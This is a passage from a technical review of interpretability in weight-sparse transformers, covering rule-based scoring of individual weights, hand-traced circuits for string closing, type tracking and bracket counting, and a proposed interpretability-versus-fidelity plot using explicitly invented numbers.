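Here $\text{CE}_0$ is the original model's loss, $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies, and $\Delta\text{CE}$ is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere. The inverse uses the same formula but keeps the weight active only where the rule does not apply. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, and a rule passes if its score is at least 0.75.

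Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only elsewhere leaves an increase of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The resulting score is 0.8, and the rule passes. A rule that applied everywhere would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so a rule is allowed to apply to at most half of the text.

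The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples is reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
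| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, matching the results for one new sample. The stricter test roughly halves the sparse models' rates and cuts the dense models' rates by more than half. For the two short-story models, the sparse model's rate goes from about two times the dense model's to about six times.

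This is the best evidence so far that sparsity makes individual connections easier to explain, because it includes dense controls and tests on new text. Single weights matter less in dense models, which makes their scores noisier. The sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights of similar importance, although the dense models had few important weights to compare. The absolute rates are less certain than the ranking, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points.

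The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most check only the current token, for example whether it is "import" or "from". None tracks a state such as being inside an open string. The rules can still give detail that a label for a whole neuron would leave out. For example, one neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights have separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

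### Whole circuits

Gao and colleagues traced whole circuits by hand in weight-sparse transformers. They chose three tasks because they seemed simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each, including the time spent changing activations to check their descriptions.

The circuit that closes a string is the clearest. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

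The circuit that tracks a variable's type works in two steps. Suppose the code sets a variable called "current" to an empty set. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that creates the set. When "current" appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and retrieves the type.

The explanations use far fewer edges than the circuits' parts have in total:

| Circuit | Main parts | Edges in the explanation | All edges to the rest of the network |
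|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 9 | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | Not reported | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 4 in a simplified diagram | 283 |

The explanation leaves out 59 of the bracket circuit's neurons and attention channels, which account for 1,217 of its 1,500 edges.

Without a task to show which edges to follow, the reader has to consider everything in the last column. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the string circuit without task-specific data, but they think the variable circuit might be difficult and the bracket circuit probably would be. So having few connections has not made the network readable from its weights alone, even in some of the sparsest language models available.

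The bracket circuit is nevertheless understood well enough to predict mistakes nobody had looked for, which is a demanding test. The circuit averages its signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so long lists should weaken the signal and cause errors. Suppose the model treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, so the model closes the list correctly. Two in twenty tokens give only 0.1, so the model should close the list as if it were flat. The real model's errors on long lists closely tracked the strength of the averaged signal.

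We don't know how much easier the sparse circuits were to understand, because Gao and colleagues did not spend a day on each of the corresponding dense circuits, which had about 16 times as many edges. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". A direct test would be to give people circuits for the same task from models of different sparsity, allow the same time for each, and ask them to predict what each model does on new prompts.

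### Plotting interpretability against fidelity

Published trade-off plots, including those of Gao and colleagues and Farnik and colleagues, mostly use sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability. They are useful for comparing training methods, but they can't show that sparser graphs are easier to understand, because using sparsity as the stand-in already assumes that they are.

A test of the assumption should plot, on the vertical axis, a score that can be raised only by understanding the connections. For example, the score could measure how well a person or a language model predicts where a latent fires in new text, given the labels and weights of its upstream connections but no examples of its activations. Unlike fuzzing, this would directly test whether the connections explain the latent.

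The horizontal axis should be the loss of fidelity, such as the KL divergence from the original model with all the reconstructions inserted at once. Each trained model is one point, labelled with its $C$. The same readers should also try the task with randomly chosen upstream latents in place of the real ones, to show how much they can guess. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

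| $C$ | KL divergence | Accuracy with real connections | Accuracy with random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.10 | 60% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 63% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 80% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 82% | 55% |

Here, going from 100 connections to 20 doubles the KL divergence but makes the latents much more predictable, as Drori would expect. Going from 20 to 5 triples the divergence and raises accuracy by only two points, so it would hardly be worthwhile. If accuracy stayed near 60% at every $C$, the main reason for training sparse connections would be in doubt.

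Methods that define connections differently should be compared at equal KL divergence rather than equal $C$. A Jacobian SAE and a learned mask could then appear on the same plot even though their connection counts mean different things. Showing the spread across latents would also help, since an average could hide a few heavily connected latents that nobody can predict.
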